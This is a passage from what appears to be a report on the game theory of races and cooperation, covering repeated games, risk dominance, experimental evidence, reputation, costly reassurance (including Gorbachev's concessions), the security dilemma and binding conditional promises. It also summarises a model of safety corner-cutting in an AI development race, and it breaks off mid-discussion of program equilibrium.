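Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem because it circulated among them before anyone published it. It holds that if players are patient enough, an equilibrium can produce any pair of average payoffs the game allows, as long as each player gets more than he could guarantee himself. In the running example, each player can guarantee himself 1 by always defecting. The players can therefore sustain 3 each, but also 2 each, or a lopsided arrangement in which one player defects every second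 round while the other always cooperates, which gives them averages of 4 and 1.5. The exploited player accepts this because resisting would leave him with 1.

A prisoner's dilemma therefore doesn't always make a race inevitable. Restraint can be an equilibrium if the players will keep meeting and care enough about the future. But the theorem doesn't show that they will reach it. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium at every discount factor, because if one player will defect in every round no matter what, the other can only lose by cooperating.

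The economist Jean Tirole called this multiplicity of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches". A common response is to assume that players settle on an equilibrium that is best for them. That doesn't help anyone asking whether a race is inevitable, because they need to know whether players will reach such an equilibrium.

### Pessimism inside the repeated game

Suppose each player chooses at the start between grim trigger and always defecting. Each entry in the table is a player's total discounted payoff over the whole game. T is the payoff from always defecting against grim trigger, R the payoff when both follow grim trigger, P the payoff when both always defect, and S the payoff from following grim trigger against a rival who always defects.

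| Discount factor | T | R | P | S | Belief threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 8 | 12 | 4 | 3 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 14 | 30 | 10 | 9 | About 6% |

Above a discount factor of 1/2, R is larger than T and P is larger than S, which makes the choice an assurance game. A player's best choice now depends on what he expects the rival to do, which it didn't without repetition. At a discount factor of 0.6, a player should follow grim trigger only if he thinks the rival is at least 50% likely to follow it too. If two players each think the probability is 40%, both will defect forever and never find out that they could have sustained cooperation.

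At 0.9 a player needs to be only about 6% confident. Misplaced trust always costs him exactly 1, since he stops cooperating after one bad round, while the gain from well-placed trust grows from 1 at a discount factor of 0.6 to 16 at 0.9. Someone who says "they will defect anyway" in a long relationship therefore has to be nearly certain of it before defecting is the better choice. (The numbers are the same if tit for tat takes the place of grim trigger.)

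The sucker's payoff S does not appear in the condition (T − R)/(T − P), which assumes that the rival cooperates. Blonski and Spagnolo, in *Prisoners' Other Dilemma*, objected that standard models of cartels and long-term contracts ignored this payoff for the same reason. They found that for a significant range of payoffs and discount factors, cooperation is an equilibrium but defecting is risk-dominant. With the running payoffs, this range runs from 0.5 to 0.6. In general, cooperation becomes risk-dominant when

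δ ≥ (T − R + P − S) / (T − S).

If a lone cooperator lost 4 instead of getting 0, cooperation would still be an equilibrium at discount factors of 1/2 or more, but it would be risk-dominant only from about 0.78. At a discount factor of 0.9, the belief threshold would rise from 6% to 24%. A government that fears it could not survive a rival's first defection can have good reason to race even when both sides value the future highly. In *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011) used a set of axioms to derive a stricter threshold than the standard one, and found in an experiment that it predicted behaviour well.

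### How people play in the laboratory

Experimenters imitate an open-ended relationship by letting a game continue after each round with a fixed, known probability, which serves as the discount factor. When the game ends, the players start a new one, usually with somebody else. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers for their survey *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016; final version 2018). The table gives the percentage of players who cooperated in the first round of their first, seventh and fifteenth games.

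| Cooperation is | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not an equilibrium | 34 | 14 | 17 |
| An equilibrium | 51 | 49 | 53 |
| Not risk-dominant | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| Risk-dominant | 54 | 56 | 63 |

When cooperation is not an equilibrium, players mostly learn to defect. When it is, only about half cooperate even after fourteen games of practice, so it is wrong to assume that players settle on the best equilibrium. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that when cooperation is an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, it is about as rare as in games played only once.

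Risk dominance doesn't guarantee cooperation either. The survey includes three sets of payoffs that experimenters tested with a continuation probability of 7/8, and cooperation is risk-dominant in all of them. In one, the belief threshold is about 5%, and 86% of players cooperated at the start of their seventh game. In the other two it is 29% and 35%, and only about a third cooperated. High cooperation seems to require a threshold low enough that even a suspicious player will risk cooperating.

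Experience with earlier partners also matters. People were 12 percentage points more likely to begin by cooperating if their previous partner had done so, even though they were usually about to play with somebody else. Dal Bó and Fréchette suggest that when beliefs start near the threshold, a few chance encounters could lead similar groups to very different habits, though they did not measure this. Such divergence is what one would expect if beliefs about cooperation were self-fulfilling.

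The players' plans look much like those in the theory. Always defecting, grim trigger and tit for tat accounted for most of the plans in 15 of the 17 treatments where researchers had estimated players' plans or asked players for them. Breitmoser (2013), in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, argued instead that people act at random after a round in which one player cooperated and the other defected. In reply to a later version of his argument, Dal Bó and Fréchette reported that five simple plans, with no randomness and no allowance for mistakes, fit 84% of experienced play in games longer than one round.

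Kindness seems to explain little of this cooperation. When cooperation is an equilibrium, people who give more money away in other experiments don't cooperate more, and the most common reason players gave for cooperating was to earn the most points in the long run. So a rival who isn't well-meaning can still be worth trusting, but he has to expect that defecting would leave him worse off later.

In *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, Andres (2024) proposed a different critical discount factor for players who can communicate before choosing their plans, and found that it predicted cooperation where the usual thresholds did not.

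### A known last round

Suppose one of the petrol stations will close on 31 December and both owners know it. On the last day, neither has any future cooperation to protect, so both undercut. On 30 December, they know they will undercut each other the next day whatever they do, so they undercut then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day, back to when they learned of the closure. Cooperation unravels however long the game is, provided both know when it ends and that the other can follow this reasoning.

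*Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) compared games that ended at random with games of a known length, and found that uncertainty about the end significantly reduced opportunism. Cooperation typically collapses in the final round of fixed-length games, but not in games with a random end. Concern for reputation can explain why people still often cooperate in the early rounds of a fixed-length game.

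### Late and mistaken information

A player can punish only what he knows about. If it takes k rounds for the rival to notice a defection and respond, the defector collects T for k rounds instead of one, and the condition becomes

δᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With the running payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, cooperation can survive a delay of six rounds but not seven. At 0.6 it cannot survive a delay of two. (In a race that risks a shared disaster, a detection lag brings further dangers.)

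Under grim trigger, a single false alarm about cheating ends cooperation for good. If both players see a false alarm after 5% of cooperative rounds, cooperation at a discount factor of 0.9 is worth about 24 to each of them instead of 30. Cooperating is still better than defecting, but both players know that cooperation will eventually collapse even if neither cheats.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed how a cartel can keep cooperating despite this problem. Its members agree to restrict output to keep the price high, but they can't see how much the others produce. They see only the market price, which falls if a member overproduces but also if customers buy less. The firms therefore set a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all compete for a set period and then go back to restricting output.

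In this equilibrium no firm ever cheats, so when the price falls, every firm knows that weak demand is the cause. The firms start a price war anyway, because if low prices went unpunished, each firm would start overproducing.

In Green and Porter's example, the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger in any normal week and a price war lasts ten weeks, so the industry has about one price war a year. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for the American railway cartel of the 1880s. In the model, price wars sustain the cartel, though observers usually take them as a sign that a cartel is breaking up. By the same reasoning, a bout of racing between two rivals does not show that restraint has failed for good, at least if they have a way to return to it. But the model applies only to a stable industry whose members all see the same price and know one another's costs.

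People in laboratory experiments also adapt to noise. In an experiment that Dal Bó and Fréchette describe, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber randomly reversed players' choices, one time in eight in most treatments. Two groups of plans contained nearly all those that began with cooperation and either tolerated a first offence or returned to cooperation after punishing one. Together, these groups made up 47% of plans without noise and 74% with it.

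Cooperation is more fragile when each player sees only a private, unreliable signal of what the other did. Matsushima and Toyama ran such an experiment with payoffs and a discount factor that strongly favoured cooperation. When the signals were right 90% of the time, 78% of players began by cooperating. When they were right 60% of the time, 44% did, which is roughly the rate Dal Bó and Fréchette would expect in a game played only once.

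### Many players

When there are only two players, grim trigger punishes the one who defected. In a larger group, a price war or a general return to racing hurts everyone, including those who cooperated. The firms in Green and Porter's model have this problem because they cannot tell which firm to suspect.

As in a single game, pessimism is easier to justify in a larger group if one defector can ruin cooperation for everyone. With ten players, the running payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, the 6% threshold applies to the chance that all nine others will follow grim trigger. If their choices are independent, a player must think each of them is about 73% likely to follow it to reach that threshold. With a hundred players, the figure is about 97%.

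In theory, cooperation can survive even if people keep changing partners and never learn their partners' identities. If everybody who meets a defector starts defecting too, one defection spreads through the group until it reaches the person who began it. Duffy and Ochs tested this with groups of six and fourteen, at a continuation probability of 0.9. Although cooperation was an equilibrium, it fell with experience to about the level of a game played once, while pairs who stayed together kept cooperating. Camera and Casari found more cooperation in groups of four, but their payoffs would have led many people to cooperate even in a single game.

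Whether repeated interaction sustains cooperation depends on more than the number of players. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) reviews the theory and emphasises who meets whom, what people can observe, and which rewards and punishments are feasible. For example, ten governments are better placed to sustain cooperation if each can see which of the others has defected and act against that one than if they can see only that someone has defected.

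### A prize that ends the game

Retaliation deters a rival only if he will still be vulnerable to it after defecting. With the running payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, grim trigger can deter a player from taking any prize T up to 21. But if the first to defect becomes so strong that the loser can never hurt him, and he still gets 3 a round afterward, no discount factor is high enough to deter him, because he gains the prize without losing any later payoffs.

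*Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), revised as *To regulate or not*, models a race in which the importance of the prize varies. Two teams each need W steps to reach supremacy in some field of AI. A team that follows safety procedures bears a cost c and completes one step per round. A team that ignores them avoids this cost and completes s steps, where s is more than 1. In each round the teams share a market benefit b in proportion to their speed. The first to finish takes a prize B, or the teams split it if they finish together.

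A team that always cuts corners has a probability p of a setback that wipes out everything it has gained. In each round, its unsafe work may also be discovered, in which case it loses that round's benefit.

Some teams in the model are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others are conditionally safe, meaning they play tit for tat. The simulations use a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever is doing better and occasionally try something else at random.

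When the prize is near, it dwarfs the market benefits. Take W = 100, B = 10,000 and s = 1.5, and leave the market benefits out. Two safe teams each get half the prize over 100 rounds, an average of 50 a round. Two unsafe teams finish in about 67 rounds and average 75 each, multiplied by the chance 1 − p of avoiding a setback. An unsafe team facing a safe one takes the whole prize, for an average of 150(1 − p), and the safe team gets nothing. It follows that:

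- if p is below 1/3, both teams do better if both are unsafe;
- if p is between 1/3 and 2/3, they are in a prisoner's dilemma;
- if p is between 2/3 and about 0.78, they are in an assurance game in which racing is risk-dominant;
- if p is above about 0.78, they are still in an assurance game, but safety is risk-dominant.

Han and colleagues treat the range from 1/3 to 0.78 as a single "dilemma zone", where both teams would be better off choosing safety but imitation leads to racing. In general, the zone runs from 1 − 1/s to 1 − 1/(3s). The difference between the lower and upper parts of this zone matters for the inevitability argument, because a team that trusted its rival would still race in the lower part but hold back in the upper part.

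Tit for tat does not change these limits. A conditionally safe team works safely in the first round and falls half a step behind an unsafe rival. It then matches the rival's speed for the rest of the race but never closes the gap, so it loses the entire prize. In the first version's simulation of a near prize with p = 0.75, everyone is unsafe 81% of the time.

When the prize is a million steps away, it adds only 0.01 a round, so the market benefits determine the outcome. Losing half a step at the start now barely reduces a team's payoff, while an unsafe team facing a conditional one loses its speed advantage after one round. At the same risk of a setback, the unsafe share falls to between 13% and 20%. Conditional teams do better than unconditionally safe ones when unsafe work is unlikely to be detected. Han and colleagues concluded that reciprocity is irrelevant when the prize is near and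 is enough by itself when the prize is distant.

The published payoffs overstate how much reciprocity helps. A conditional team that retaliates develops just as unsafely as its rival, yet the formula for its payoff leaves out the risk of a setback. With a detection chance of 10%, b = 4 and c = 1, the published formulas make conditional safety risk-dominant against racing once p exceeds about 25%. Adding the missing risk raises this threshold to about 50%. The threshold for unconditional safety is about 56%, so reciprocity still lowers it, but by much less than under the published formulas.

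The limits for a near prize also depend on how the model measures success. It averages payoffs per round, so finishing in two-thirds of the time makes the prize worth 50% more. If the teams cared about total winnings instead, joint safety would be better for them at almost any risk of a setback, and racing would prevail against their common interest at risks from near zero to about 67%.

Cooperation is harder to sustain with more competitors, because a single unsafe team can win the race and a larger group is more likely to include one. Han and colleagues found that when the prize is near and there are many teams, no conditions remain under which teams choose safety voluntarily.

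The first version of the paper also warns that advertising the imminent arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can handle a broad range of intellectual tasks) could speed up the race and weaken safety precautions. All the teams in the model know how far away the prize is, but real competitors have to guess. A team that wrongly believes the prize is close has the same reason to stop reciprocating as a team that is right.

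## How reputation and costly reassurance change expectations

The two petrol stations stop cooperating as soon as they know the closing date, because each owner is sure that the other is selfish and can reason backwards from the last day. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, found that a small doubt about whether the other player is selfish can restore cooperation for most of a long game, because each player then has a reputation to protect.

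### A small chance of meeting a reciprocator

Suppose one station will close on 31 December, and its competitor's owner (the doubter) thinks there is a 10% chance that the owner of the closing station (the rival) plays tit for tat as a matter of principle. In fact the rival is selfish, and he knows what the doubter thinks. With the running prisoner's dilemma payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), the reasoning goes like this:

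1. If the rival undercuts without provocation, the doubter learns that he is selfish. The old argument then applies, and both undercut until the end for 1 a day.
2. The doubter can hold his price until the rival undercuts, and undercut from then on. Compared with permanent price-cutting, this earns 2 more a day against a true reciprocator and loses at most 1 in total against a selfish rival. With 100 days left, he can expect to come out at least 19 ahead.
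3. The rival can share in this gain by imitating a reciprocator. If he copies the doubter's moves a day late, his total is never more than 5 below the doubter's.
4. Undercutting first would bring the rival at most 4 extra on one day, and nothing extra later. So he keeps up the imitation while enough days remain.

For these numbers, Kreps and colleagues' formula guarantees that the selfish rival will behave like a reciprocator as long as more than 62 days remain. If the doubter's estimate is 1% instead of 10%, the threshold is 602 days. Neither threshold depends on the length of the game. In a 365-day game with the 10% estimate, both owners keep their prices up for at least the first 302 days, provided they don't settle on an equilibrium when another would make one of them better off and neither worse off. The thresholds are loose, so the period of price-cutting at the end may be much shorter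 than they allow.

The doubter learns nothing from most of this good behaviour, because while a selfish rival would also be certain to hold his price, the estimate that the rival is a reciprocator stays at 10%. His behaviour becomes informative only near the end, when a selfish rival might stop holding his price. Suppose that by late December a selfish rival would hold his price on any given day with probability 1/2, whereas a reciprocator always would. Each day of good behaviour then doubles the odds that he is a reciprocator, from 1:9 to 2:9, 4:9 and 8:9, which raises the doubter's estimate from 10% to 18%, 31% and 47%. One unprovoked undercut would reduce it to zero.

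On 30 December the doubter should still hold his price if he thinks the rival is at least 1/3 likely to be a reciprocator. Holding brings him 3 and then 5 against a reciprocator, and 0 and then 1 against a selfish rival. Undercutting brings him 5 and then 1, or 1 and then 1. Three days of good behaviour have therefore carried him across the threshold. (The daily probability of 1/2 is only an illustration. Kreps and colleagues did not set out the last rounds in full, because play there is very complex.)

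Reputation can sustain restraint even when a player knows that its rival is selfish, as long as the rival isn't sure that the player knows. The rival keeps acting like a committed reciprocator, and the player pretends to believe it, because both profit. Similar doubts spread fear from one player to the next in global games, where the remote possibility is that the venture is worthless, but here they spread restraint because there is a remote possibility that the rival is a committed reciprocator.

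The result is different if each owner instead thinks the other might have assurance payoffs, and so might enjoy mutual cooperation. Cooperation until the last few rounds is again an equilibrium, but only if each expects the other to cooperate, and permanent defection is also an equilibrium. If only one owner has this doubt, permanent defection is the only equilibrium. The inevitability argument therefore fails outright only when there is some chance that the rival always reciprocates. If the rival might only have assurance payoffs, expecting defection can still lead to it.

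In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the 1982 model in the laboratory and found that it predicted people's behavior well. In a race, though, a reputation is worth little once a decisive prize is near, for the same reason that reciprocity fails at that point.

### What a concession has to cost

Rivals who already distrust each other may never begin to cooperate, so neither can build a record of cooperation. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, the political scientist Kydd (2000) asked when a deliberate concession could substitute for that record, and he developed the answer in his book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). The concession has to be a costly signal, which shows good intentions because a player with bad intentions would lose more than it gained by sending it.

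Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out Kydd's model with these payoffs:

| | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy player | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Exploiter | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

A trustworthy player has the payoffs of an assurance game, and an exploiter has those of a prisoner's dilemma. Each player knows their own type and thinks the other is trustworthy with probability t. They play a trial round and then a main round. The trial's payoffs are the main round's multiplied by α, so at α = 0.2 the trial has one-fifth the stakes. In a single round, a trustworthy player's belief threshold for cooperating would be 1/2, so two trustworthy players with t = 1/3 would both defect.

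The trial identifies the players if the trustworthy ones cooperate in it and the exploiters don't. A player who passes it can expect to gain 2t in the main round. With probability t the other is trustworthy and will cooperate, which is worth 2 to a trustworthy player who cooperates in return and 2 to an exploiter who cheats. But the two types pay different prices to pass. Cooperating in the trial costs an exploiter α whatever the other does. It costs a trustworthy player α if the other is an exploiter, but it gains him α if the other is trustworthy, so his average cost is α(1 − 2t). The concession persuades if

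α(1 − 2t) ≤ 2t ≤ α.

The trustworthy player's loss is on the left, the value of being trusted is in the middle, and the exploiter's loss is on the right. At t = 1/3, the trial must be between 2/3 and 2 times as important as the main round. Below that range, some exploiters cooperate in the trial so that they can cheat later, and above it, trustworthy players won't take the risk of cooperating.

Kydd concluded that two trustworthy states can always reassure each other, however mistrustful they are at first. For any t above zero some trial does satisfy the inequality, but the range narrows fast:

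| Initial trust (t) | Smallest trial that persuades | Largest trial a trustworthy player will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.67 | 2 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 0.0200 | 0.0204 |

At 1% trust, the two sides would have to agree on how much the trial matters to within about 2%, and no government can measure a concession that finely. Everybody defecting in both rounds is also always an equilibrium. Kydd set it aside as unrealistic because players who trust each other enough could do better, but people who call a race inevitable expect this very equilibrium.

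Offensive realists in international relations hold that states must assume the worst about each other, and they doubt that a concession of the right size is ever available. Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them students, and found that concessions worked as Kydd described. Trustworthy players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves in the smallest trials and nearly 85% in the largest. Trustworthy pairs cooperated most in the main round after medium-sized trials.

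Players cooperated far less than the model predicts, however. In 14 of the 18 conditions, trustworthy pairs should always have cooperated in the main round. Even at the best trial size, they did so just over 40% of the time, or 54% when initial trust was two in three. Trustworthy players also defected in 43% of the trials in which cooperating would have earned them more. In one condition, cooperating in the trial was worth $0.91 on average and defecting $0.65. Those who defected guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated.

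The behavior of students playing for small sums is weak evidence of how governments behave. But many of these players were too pessimistic even though they knew the exact odds that their partner was trustworthy.

### Gorbachev's concessions

In December 1987 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty with the United States that abolished both countries' ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States and let American inspectors in to check. In 1988 it began to withdraw from Afghanistan. That December, Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by half a million men and pull six tank divisions out of Eastern Europe.

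Kydd used his model to interpret these steps, and the troop cuts fit it best. A Soviet government that planned to attack or intimidate Western Europe would have needed those tanks, so it would have lost more by giving them up than it gained from a friendlier West. A government that only wanted security could accept the cuts because its nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. The missile treaty was a weaker signal, since the Soviet Union kept other missiles that could reach the same targets and an exploiter might have signed too. But it was a sensible first step between governments that had little trust in each other, and the larger concession followed a year later.

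The political scientist Robert Jervis thought such a change was overdue. In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (2001), he argued that the Soviet Union had made itself less safe by keeping an oversized army in Europe and preparing it to attack. He found no reason to believe that Soviet leaders after 1950 ever seriously considered an unprovoked all-out invasion, but Western leaders facing that army had to assume the worst. The posture survived because few Soviet civilians knew much about it and Leonid Brezhnev did not want to challenge the military.

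It is harder to say how much the concessions themselves changed American minds. The Soviet economy was in trouble, so even a hostile government might have wanted to save money and recover, which lowers the exploiter's cost in the inequality. Gorbachev also loosened censorship and allowed contested elections, which may have persuaded American leaders more than any treaty did. *Power, interests and trust* (Forsberg, 1999) describes the end of the Cold War as a process of growing trust, but several things were building that trust at once.

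A concession that succeeds as a signal can still disappoint the side that makes it. Jervis reports the view of "revisionist" historians that the United States answered Gorbachev's concessions with further demands until the Soviet Union dissolved. A concession is also useless if there is no trustworthy player to reassure. Jervis could not imagine any reasonable American effort that would have persuaded Stalin to do without nuclear weapons, which supports the pragmatists of 1949.

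### When defensive arming looks hostile

Past conduct can also push a rival's belief across the threshold in the wrong direction. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gave the standard account of the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Before the First World War, the British Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Grey was right about the invasion, but the British often overlooked that their own navy, which they needed to protect their shipping, could seize Germany's colonies and cut off its trade whenever the two countries quarrelled.

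In Jervis's spiral model, one state arms for its own protection, which makes its neighbour feel less safe, so the neighbour arms too. The first state is sure its peaceful intentions are obvious, so it concludes that the neighbour armed for some reason other than fear, and it arms further.

The first state's mistake is in how it reads the evidence. Suppose it is 80% sure that its neighbour is peaceful, and then sees the neighbour arm. A hostile neighbour would certainly have armed. If the state thinks a peaceful neighbour was only 20% likely to arm, because it had nothing to fear, its confidence falls to 44%. If it understands that its own weapons made even a peaceful neighbour 80% likely to arm, its confidence falls only to 76%. With the running assurance payoffs, the belief threshold for restraint is 2/3, so the state races in the first case and shows restraint in the second (assuming that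 a peaceful neighbour would return it).

An exchange in the American Senate in 1949 illustrates the first reading. Senator Tom Connally asked whether any nation that was not planning aggression had reason to fear the new NATO treaty. Secretary of State Acheson agreed that none did, and said that any nation that thought the treaty was aimed at it should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." On this view, a Soviet objection to the treaty could only be a sign of guilt.

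Ordinary citizens may show the same tendency. In a survey experiment of a representative sample of Americans, Kim (2022), in *Quick on the Draw*, found that people took another state's aggressive acts as evidence of deep hostility but were more sceptical of other signals. Who knows about a misperception also matters. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, conclude from their models that public misperceptions eventually lead to cooperation, whereas private ones lead to conflict.

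### The wish to look resolute

Governments also worry about seeming weak. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, distinguishes reassurance, in which a state tries to show that its goals are compatible with its rival's, from coercive bargaining, in which it helps to seem reluctant to concede. A state usually has to do both at once with the same rival, a difficulty Jervis noted in 1978. A state that stresses how much it gains from cooperation gives its rival a reason to trust it, but also shows that the rival could pressure it by threatening to stop cooperating.

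During the Cold War, both superpowers tended to try to look tough. American leaders believed that if they failed to defend one country against communism, everyone would expect them to fail elsewhere, so adversaries would push harder and allies would lose heart. This domino theory helps to explain why the United States fought so hard in Vietnam, a country that had little value to it in itself. Stalin told his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that the Soviet Union would get nothing serious from the Americans and British if it gave in to intimidation or showed uncertainty. A government that stands firm everywhere for fear of looking weak behaves much like one that wants to expand, so its rival has to guess its motive.

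A reputation for reciprocity avoids some of this trouble, because a tit-for-tat player neither gives in to aggression nor starts it. But to keep that reputation, a government must be able to show who moved first, and in a spiral each side sincerely believes the other did.

### A false belief that experience never corrects

A false belief about a rival can survive years of dealing with him. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Levine (1993) described in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, each player chooses his best reply to what he believes about the others, and his beliefs are correct about everything that happens in the game. But his beliefs about how the others would respond to moves he never makes can be wrong, and he never sees anything that contradicts them. Fudenberg and Levine (2009) later called such beliefs "superstitions" in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*.

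Suppose that each year, with the assurance payoffs from the running example (T = 3, R = 4, P = 2, S = 0), one country chooses whether to race and its rival then responds. The rival would answer restraint with restraint, but the first country puts the chance of this at only 30%, so it expects 1.2 from holding back and 2 from racing. It races every year, and so does the rival. After twenty years, the first country has seen its rival race every time and feels vindicated. But a rival who reciprocates and one bent on racing would both have raced every year, so the first country can't tell from the record which kind it faces.

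In this case, the first premise of the inevitability argument, that the others will race whatever we do, combines a true claim with a false one. The rival will race, but it does so because the first country races, and it would not race if the first country held back. The claim that it would race regardless stays false for as long as the race lasts, unlike a self-fulfilling belief, but twenty years of accurate forecasts that the rival will race make it look well supported.

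People may not notice that they have left an option out. Jervis found a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It considered what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did. If both did, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off. The memorandum recommended building and never mentioned that neither side might build.

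### Whether the belief is safe to test

The remedy seems to be for the first country to hold back once. If the rival reciprocates, the first country gets 4 a year instead of 2 from then on. If the rival races, the first country loses 2 that year and goes back to racing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the possible gain is worth 20 in total, so the test is worthwhile if the chance of success is above about 9%. The country with a 30% estimate ought to try it. A government that cares only about this year would need a 50% chance.

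One objection is that a country may lose far more than 2 in a round where it is exploited. If S is −98 instead of 0, it loses 100 if the test fails, and it needs to be 83% sure of its rival before it tries. Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited was the strongest driver of the security dilemma. He also warned that people who understand the dilemma well can misjudge a real aggressor. Having drawn lessons from 1914, the British were inclined to see Hitler as having limited and legitimate grievances. Their policy would have suited a Germany content with the status quo, but Jervis judged that it "helped destroy Europe".

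But a test need not put everything at stake. If the country holds back on only a fiftieth of what it is competing over, it again loses 2 if the test fails, and the required chance of success drops to about 10%. Kydd's inequality limits how small the test can be, because an exploiter will pass a tiny test if a large prize follows. At 30% trust, his model requires the test to be at least 0.6 times as important as the main round.

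But the exploiter behaves well in a small trial only because a much larger round follows. Jervis, following Schelling, recommended splitting one large transaction into many small ones, so that no single defection gains much compared with continued cooperation. Then no round is big enough to be worth waiting for, so even an exploiter may do best to keep cooperating, as in the repeated games.

A test of a rival's intentions can also be reversible. Under Fermi and Rabi's 1949 proposal, the United States could have resumed work after a Soviet explosion. McMahon feared that it would then be too late to catch up, whereas opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had a large enough margin of safety to withstand even a Soviet lead. They disagreed more about the danger of misjudging Stalin's intentions than about the intentions themselves.

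Being cheated is more dangerous for some countries than for others. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait for an aggressor to reveal itself, because the sea gave it time to respond. Austria, with strong powers on its borders, would already have been in grave danger by then. So the side that can best survive being cheated should hold back first. Protecting weapons, as Schelling advised, also makes it less dangerous to test the other side, as long as the country doesn't become more threatening as well.

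Some choices can't be divided or undone, such as whether to release a technology that nobody could recall. Even a successful test shows only what the current government wants, and Jervis pointed out that leaders can't bind their successors. In such cases a government needs a way to make its promise binding.

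## How binding and conditional promises work

### Giving up an option

A player who gives up one of his own options can change what his rival does. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, explained this with a house worth $20,000 to a buyer. The buyer would like to pay $16,000, but the seller knows he would go higher. So the buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third person that he won't pay more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, so he would rather walk away. A seller who knows about the bet can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

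If the seller never hears of the bet, the buyer has limited his own options and gained nothing. The seller might also pay the third person a modest sum to cancel the bet, so Schelling suggested betting with many people, because bringing them all into the negotiation would be too expensive.

Players can bind themselves to race as well as to hold back. In the game of chicken, a driver can commit to going straight by disabling the brakes, but if both drivers do this at the same moment, they collide. Schelling described the same danger for people who bargain by letter, since each may sign a final offer before the other's arrives, leaving both bound to incompatible positions.

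### Three promises in two games

Suppose a player binds himself to cooperate whatever his rival does. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used throughout this report (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), the rival gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, so he defects and the promiser gets 0.

In the assurance game (T = 3, R = 4, P = 2, S = 0), the same promise is enough if the rival sees it before he moves. He then gets 4 by cooperating and 3 by defecting, so both cooperate. His belief threshold is 2/3, so he cooperates if he thinks the promise is at least 2/3 likely to hold. The promiser's risk is that the rival actually has prisoner's dilemma payoffs and will defect. If both would otherwise race for 2 each, the promiser gains 2 if he has judged the rival correctly and loses 2 if he hasn't, so he needs to be at least 50% sure.

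A bare statement of intent, such as "we plan to hold back", is cheap talk. Defecting is still the best reply in the prisoner's dilemma, and in the assurance game a player who intends to race would say the same thing.

A conditional commitment works in both games. Let each player have the option of signing a binding promise to cooperate if the other signs the same promise, and to defect if he doesn't. The prisoner's dilemma then has the following payoffs, with the row player's first:

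| | Sign | Cooperate without signing | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sign** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Cooperate without signing** | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Joint signing leads to joint cooperation, and it is an equilibrium because a player who refuses to sign while the other signs gets at most 1 instead of 3. Signing never gives a player less than the alternatives, whatever the other player does. Even a player who is sure that his rival will defect loses nothing by signing, so the belief threshold is zero. In the assurance game, signing is also safe for a player whose rival will either sign or race. If the rival races, the signer races too and gets the 2 he would have got anyway.

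A pragmatist can accept a binding, conditional promise as an answer to the inevitability argument. He can still believe that he should race if a rival races, because the promise lets him do so, and he can sign it without trusting anyone.

The race can still happen because joint refusal is also an equilibrium, since neither player gains by signing alone. Beliefs also start to matter again, but only slightly, if signing itself reduces a player's payoff. When this reduction is 0.1, a player in the prisoner's dilemma should sign if he thinks the other is at least 5% likely to sign.

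### Promises that refer to each other

Conditional promises that depend on each other can fail to determine a single outcome. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, imagine two shops that both advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements, because each price would have to be $50 below the other. Two players in a prisoner's dilemma who each promise to match the other's action have the opposite problem, because joint cooperation and joint defection would each keep both promises.

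The solution is to make each promise depend on the other promise as written, not on the action it produces. If each shop must undercut the other's *posted* price, both sell at $450 and the calculation ends.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, worked this out for players who act through computer programs. (Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, trace the idea to a 1988 article by Howard.) Each player hands in a program that can read the text of both programs before it chooses an action. Suppose both hand in this one:

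*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise, defect.*

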